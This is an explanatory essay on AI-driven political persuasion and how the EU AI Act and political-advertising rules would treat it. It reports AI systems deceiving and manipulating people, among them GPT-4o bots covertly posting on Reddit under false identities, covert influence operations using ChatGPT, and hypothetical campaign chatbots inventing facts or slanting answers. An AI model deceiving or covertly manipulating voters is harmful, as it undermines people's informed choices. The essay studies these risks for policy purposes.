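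### Why election results cannot isolate the effect of AI

Republicans paid for most of the AI ads and lost badly, which might suggest that the ads failed. Tadepalli adds that if AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

Neither fact shows what AI did, because nobody knows how the same races would have gone without it. Talarico might have won by more if nobody had deepfaked him. Campaigns often spend most where they are in trouble, so heavy spending can accompany defeat even if the ads help. Polls can be wrong for other reasons, such as who answers them and who turns out to vote. They would also include anyone a chatbot had persuaded before the pollster called.

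Taylor's easy win in Wisconsin also does not show that the chatbot worked. Assuming that it does would repeat the mistake of people who took Trump's 2016 victory as evidence for Cambridge Analytica's methods.

The likely effect is also too small to detect. A gain of 18 votes per 100,000 people is about 0.02 percentage points, far smaller than a four-point polling error. Even a randomized trial could miss it. If Defend Our Courts had texted a random half of its 1.1 million voters and learned how everyone voted, chance alone would typically have made the two halves differ by about 0.1 points.

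Randomizing the people who reply would work better. A campaign could give half of them the chatbot and the other half a link to the candidate's website, then ask both groups how they voted. With 5,000 answers from each group, it could reliably detect a difference of about 3 percentage points.

### Covert influence operations

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations from Russia, China, Iran and elsewhere that used ChatGPT to influence the public. Its first report rated five of them on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2, as Tadepalli notes, and many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

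This is good evidence that producing text cheaply does not by itself attract an audience. But the first report is more than two years old. OpenAI can also describe only the operations it catches on its own service, so it would miss a group running an open-weight model on its own computers.

### Does the comparison overstate AI's power?

Felix Simon, who researches AI and news at the University of Oxford, thinks the power of microtargeting was a myth that people have now revived for AI. He argues that limited attention and settled views are the real obstacles to persuasion. The reply rates support his point about attention, but views seem less settled, at least on policy. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, 48% of participants who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human. However, the debaters had picked issues they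 expected to argue well. Lin's American participants, who were choosing between two very familiar presidential candidates, shifted much less.

Tadepalli attributes the gap between laboratory and real-world results to participants volunteering their attention and probably not holding their beliefs very strongly. Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects than to the experiments, and places AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. That estimate covers much more than arguing, including building relationships and capturing attention, so an AI could beat champion debaters in a 14-minute chat and still be less persuasive overall than a decent salesperson.

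Successful covert persuasion would be hard to see, which is the weakness of this position. Linch gives the best counterexample. Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Its accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. The same model had scored around the 78th percentile in an OpenAI test in which contractors only rated written arguments.

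The Reddit bots also used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Ethics rules keep most experimenters from testing this kind of manipulation, so their results may understate what an unscrupulous operator could achieve. However, the forum's users had asked for arguments, which most voters never do.

Simchon and his co-authors see more continuity with Cambridge Analytica. They argue that language models remove the cost limits the company faced in writing for each kind of voter. *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power* makes a similar case. This argument is right about the cost of writing, but a campaign still has to get its messages read. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. Tailoring also adds so little to a message's persuasiveness that making it cheap does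 not change much. Cheap conversation matters more, because until now a campaign needed a volunteer or a paid canvasser for each conversation.

Lukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, argues that the danger is the volume of plausible information AI can produce, not profiling. His view fits the experiments best. The AI in the 2026 study beat the debaters without using psychological profiles, and it lost its lead when it could no longer make as many claims. If he is right, Cambridge Analytica is a misleading guide to how AI persuades, even if fears about AI persuasion are justified. But 37 claims, like a tailored message, can persuade only people who read them.

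### When voters go to the chatbot themselves

Persuaders have so far had to find voters, but hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics, as Hackenburg and colleagues note. These users bring their own questions and often volunteer private details, so the company that runs the chatbot does not need to harvest their data or buy their attention.

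If 100,000 people ask a chatbot about an election, all of them are already in a conversation with it. If slanted answers changed the vote of only one in 1,000, that would still be 100 votes, more than five times the maximum calculated from the Wisconsin reply rate.

Voters now ask candidates whether what ChatGPT said about them is true, and some campaigns monitor its answers with a tool called Campsight, according to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026). NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that found chatbots often cite YouTube clips of old interviews and advised campaigns to influence chatbots' answers by publishing clearer material on specific issues.

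Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which nearly 2,900 politically unaffiliated voters under 35 could discuss their policy priorities with a voting-advice chatbot. They learned a lot but did not take up a party as a result. This is reassuring about a chatbot designed to inform people, but it doesn't show what one designed to favour a candidate would do.

Advertisers also have reason to want to appear in chatbots' answers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied commercial persuasion in conversations with AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite their work as evidence that chatbots can persuade people to make purchases. A sponsored recommendation is ordinary advertising if the user knows who paid for it, but without disclosure it is manipulation, because the user mistakes it for the assistant's own advice and cannot take the sponsor's interest into account.

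Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that the companies that build these models could gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to them. In that case, the closer parallel from 2018 is Facebook, which already had the users and data that Cambridge Analytica had to get from outside.

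## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence it adopted in 2024, bans some manipulative uses of AI. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), covers harmful manipulation and deception and took effect on 2 February 2025. It applies to companies that supply an AI system in the EU and to those that use one, so it could reach both the developer of a campaign chatbot and the party that ran it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

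The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published two days after the ban took effect, is the best guide to how regulators will read Article 5. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The Commission advises regulators to read the article's bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

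### What a regulator has to show

A practice breaks Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The AI system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group.
3. It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. They therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
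5. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice, work outside a person's awareness. Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine free choice, often by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. No one has to intend the manipulation, and the Commission points out that a system can learn such techniques from its training data or because they improve its scores in training.

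Material distortion means a substantial effect on behaviour. Regulators will normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would react. If the messages are highly personalised, regulators may instead consider how a specific individual would react. This matters for microtargeting because a message written for one anxious reader may have little effect on the average reader.

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Regulators weigh how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable those people are.

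### Where lawful persuasion ends

In the Commission's account, persuasion is done openly, with accurate information that people are free to judge. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation is mostly covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense.

Personalised advertising can be either permitted or banned. Recital 29, one of the explanatory notes that open the Act, protects "common and legitimate commercial practices" that comply with the law, including advertising. The Commission accepts ads that AI matches to a user's preferences, but it objects to a system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy.

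Another of the Commission's examples, a system that uses someone's personal data to write highly persuasive messages aimed at them, is close to what Cambridge Analytica was selling. The Commission calls this personalised manipulation, but only if it influences the person "to a point of creating significant harm". Even covert manipulation falls outside the ban if it is unlikely to cause harm. For example, a therapeutic chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking.

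### From subliminal images to manipulation

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, covered much less. It banned only subliminal techniques, and only if someone used them "in order to" distort behaviour and physical or psychological harm was likely. Another clause, which became Article 5(1)(b), banned exploiting groups who were vulnerable because of age or disability.

Critics thought the draft ban would cover almost nothing. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, concluded in *AIA in-depth #2* that it covered "a very rare and narrow set of practices". The Future of Life Institute's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022) described a system that uses sensors to detect that someone has not filled their water bottle for a while, and shows them a Coca-Cola commercial as they become thirsty. The commercial is not subliminal, because the person can see it, even if they don't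 know why it appeared at that moment.

On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its amendments, later published in the EU's Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024). They extended the ban to manipulative and deceptive techniques and covered effects as well as aims. They also replaced physical or psychological harm with "significant harm", which covers more kinds of harm but requires the harm to be more serious. The final text kept nearly all of these changes, though negotiators changed "likely" harm to "reasonably likely" harm and moved an exception for therapy from the article to Recital 29.

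Parliament voted to protect people from systems that exploit their "known or predicted personality traits", a phrase that describes psychographic targeting well. The final Article 5(1)(b) omits that phrase and covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

### How far the scandal shaped the text

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, cited Cambridge Analytica in the debate over the ban, writing in January 2022 that the firm had used Facebook data "to potentially swing elections around the world". The institute asked lawmakers to extend the ban beyond subliminal techniques and to add societal harm, such as damage to democracy, to the list of harms.

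Lawmakers made the first of these changes but not the second. Even that change may have had nothing to do with the scandal, because several other organisations had asked for it, and Facebook and Google had complained that the word "subliminal" was unclear.

In October 2018, Parliament passed a resolution on Cambridge Analytica that called for a ban on profiling for electoral purposes. That demand is closer to the EU's later rules on political advertising than to Article 5(1)(a), which does not mention elections. The Commission does not name the company in its guidance on manipulation. When it justified its draft in 2021, it warned about algorithms that predict sensitive facts about people and steer them against their own interests, but its examples of products that might do this were toys and personal assistants.

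Much more of the wording comes from older laws. The ban on subliminal techniques has a precedent in EU broadcasting law, which already prohibited them in advertising. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* also makes this connection. The language about distorted behaviour follows the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 almost word for word. Under that directive, a trader distorts consumers' behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a purchase they would not otherwise have made. The AI Act extends this test from consumers to everyone and from purchases to any decision, but adds a requirement of significant harm.

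So campaigners used the scandal to argue for a broader ban, but the record does not show that it changed the text.

### A campaign like Cambridge Analytica's

Suppose a consultancy harvested data in an EU country today as Cambridge Analytica did in the United States, and sent voters political ads matched to their predicted personalities.

A regulator could probably show that at least some of the ads used a manipulative technique. Voters would not know that they were shown an ad because of their personality score, and the European Commission considers a system likely to be manipulative if it gets around data protection law to influence people. An ad that played on the fears of people with high neuroticism scores would fit the definition better than a cheerful one for extraverts. But the article requires the AI system itself to use the technique, and Cambridge Analytica's models scored people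 while humans wrote the ads. A defence lawyer would emphasise this distinction, though the argument would fail if a language model had written the ads.

Cambridge Analytica promised clients that it could sway voters by targeting their personalities, and this sales pitch would help to prove that the firm aimed to distort behaviour.

Its effect on voters would be much harder to show. In the largest experiment, personal data added so little that a court might find only the minor influence that the Commission says the ban does not cover. A regulator would also struggle to show that the ads impaired voters' judgement or led them to vote differently. The Commission requires only a plausible link consistent with existing scientific knowledge, but that knowledge mostly supports the defence.

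Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. Someone who votes for a candidate they would otherwise have rejected has not obviously suffered physical, psychological, financial or economic harm. The Commission accepts that wider harm to society can add to these harms, but it wants the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* distinguishes significant harm from a significant effect under EU data protection law, arguing that profiling for political targeting could have such an effect on citizens without causing them significant harm.

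The AI Act lists democracy among the things it protects, so a court might treat a manipulated election as a harm to a group of people. The court would then need evidence that the campaign was likely to change the result, which nobody has produced for Cambridge Analytica's work. A company that exaggerates its powers can have the aim the Act forbids and still fall outside the ban, because a technique that barely works is unlikely to do significant harm.

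### A chatbot that argues for a candidate

A political party could build a chatbot to win voters over. The ban is unlikely to apply, however persuasive the bot is, if it discloses that it is an AI and whom it works for, and keeps to accurate facts. A large change of mind, like those in the Canadian and Polish experiments, does not by itself show impaired judgement.

Accuracy isn't a complete defence. The Commission draws on consumer case law, under which a trader can mislead people even with true information by presenting it in a distorting way. For example, a bot could make only accurate claims but leave out every fact that hurts its candidate.

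If the bot invents facts, a regulator can much more easily show that it used a deceptive technique. The Commission is lenient about accidental falsehoods only if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive settings, which the Commission says include elections. It doesn't matter whether anyone told the bot to lie. A voter who believes a false account of a candidate's record also lacks the information needed for an informed decision.

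Causation is harder to prove, because accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well in the experiments. The party could argue that a bot that made only accurate claims would have won the same votes. A regulator would have a better case against one decisive lie, such as an invented criminal conviction, than against dozens of small errors.

The regulator must then prove significant harm, and a changed vote is no more obviously a harm here than in the first case. Harm to the candidate may be easier to prove than harm to the voter, because the article also covers harm to "another person", and a politician could lose income and reputation over an invented criminal conviction. The case would also be much stronger if the bot incited violence against a minority, which the Commission gives as an example of significant harm.

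### Is the ban too narrow or too vague?

Legal scholars argued that the 2021 draft did not address AI's most dangerous capacity, which is to find and exploit the weaknesses of one particular person. The draft protected groups such as children, but a lonely widower or a man with a grudge against his employer belonged to no protected group.

The final text partly addresses this. The Commission says that loneliness and grievances still fall outside Article 5(1)(b), but that exploiting them may break Article 5(1)(a). Together with the option of assessing the effect on one individual, this brings most of the missing techniques within the ban. The harm requirement is unchanged, so a system that exploits someone's loneliness to win their vote would probably remain legal.

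Other scholars objected that "subliminal" had no clear meaning, and some proposed reading it broadly enough to include influence that people see but do not recognise. The Commission has moved towards this broader reading. Its definition includes techniques that leave people unaware of how the influence works or how it affects their decisions, which might even cover the commercial for the thirsty person.

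The AI Act does not define manipulative techniques, deceptive techniques or significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the threshold high and parts of the test very subjective, especially where a regulator must judge influence on someone's opinions. The Commission's examples settle easy cases, such as flashing images and openly personalised recommendations, but most political persuasion falls between them.

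Only enforcement will show how much the ban matters, and it has barely begun. Penalties became available on 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). No regulator appears to have announced a case under Article 5(1)(a), although complaints and early investigations often stay private.

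Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also prohibited AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). This is easier to apply than the ban on manipulation because a regulator can look at what a system produces, without having to work out what went on in anyone's mind.

### Rules on political advertising

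*Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), which governs political advertising, deals much more directly with what Cambridge Analytica did. It has applied since October 2025 and restricts the data that campaigns may use, whether or not their ads work.

Anyone who targets political ads online may use only personal data that they collected from the person concerned, and only with that person's explicit consent to this use. They may not target anyone at least a year below voting age, or profile people using special categories of data, which include religion, health, ethnic origin and political opinions. They must also label the ads as political and explain how they targeted them, including any use of AI.

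These rules would have barred the use of most of Cambridge Analytica's list, because the data on most people came from an app that someone else had used. Predicting partisanship from likes for "the Bible" would also have conflicted with the ban on profiling with special categories of data. But personality is not one of those categories, so a party could still match ads to voters' Big Five scores if the voters had taken the quiz for that purpose and explicitly agreed.

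The largest platforms responded by withdrawing from political advertising in the EU. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads before the rules applied, and Meta followed in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable. Their withdrawal closed the channel that Cambridge Analytica had relied on, even to parties that wanted to advertise lawfully, though everyone could still use ordinary unpaid posts.

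### Systems meant to influence voting

The AI Act has a separate rule for elections. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Such systems are legal, but their providers must assess and reduce the risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The category excludes tools whose output voters never directly encounter, such as software for organising a campaign. Cambridge Analytica might have used that exception for its personality scores, which only its analysts and clients saw, but a party could not use it for a chatbot that talks to voters.

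These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, summarised in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date for this group of high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. France is due to elect a president more than seven months before the duties start.

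Even then, general-purpose assistants will be harder to classify, because the category depends on what a system is for. A voter who asks an assistant about the candidates could get a slanted answer even if its provider never intended it to influence votes.
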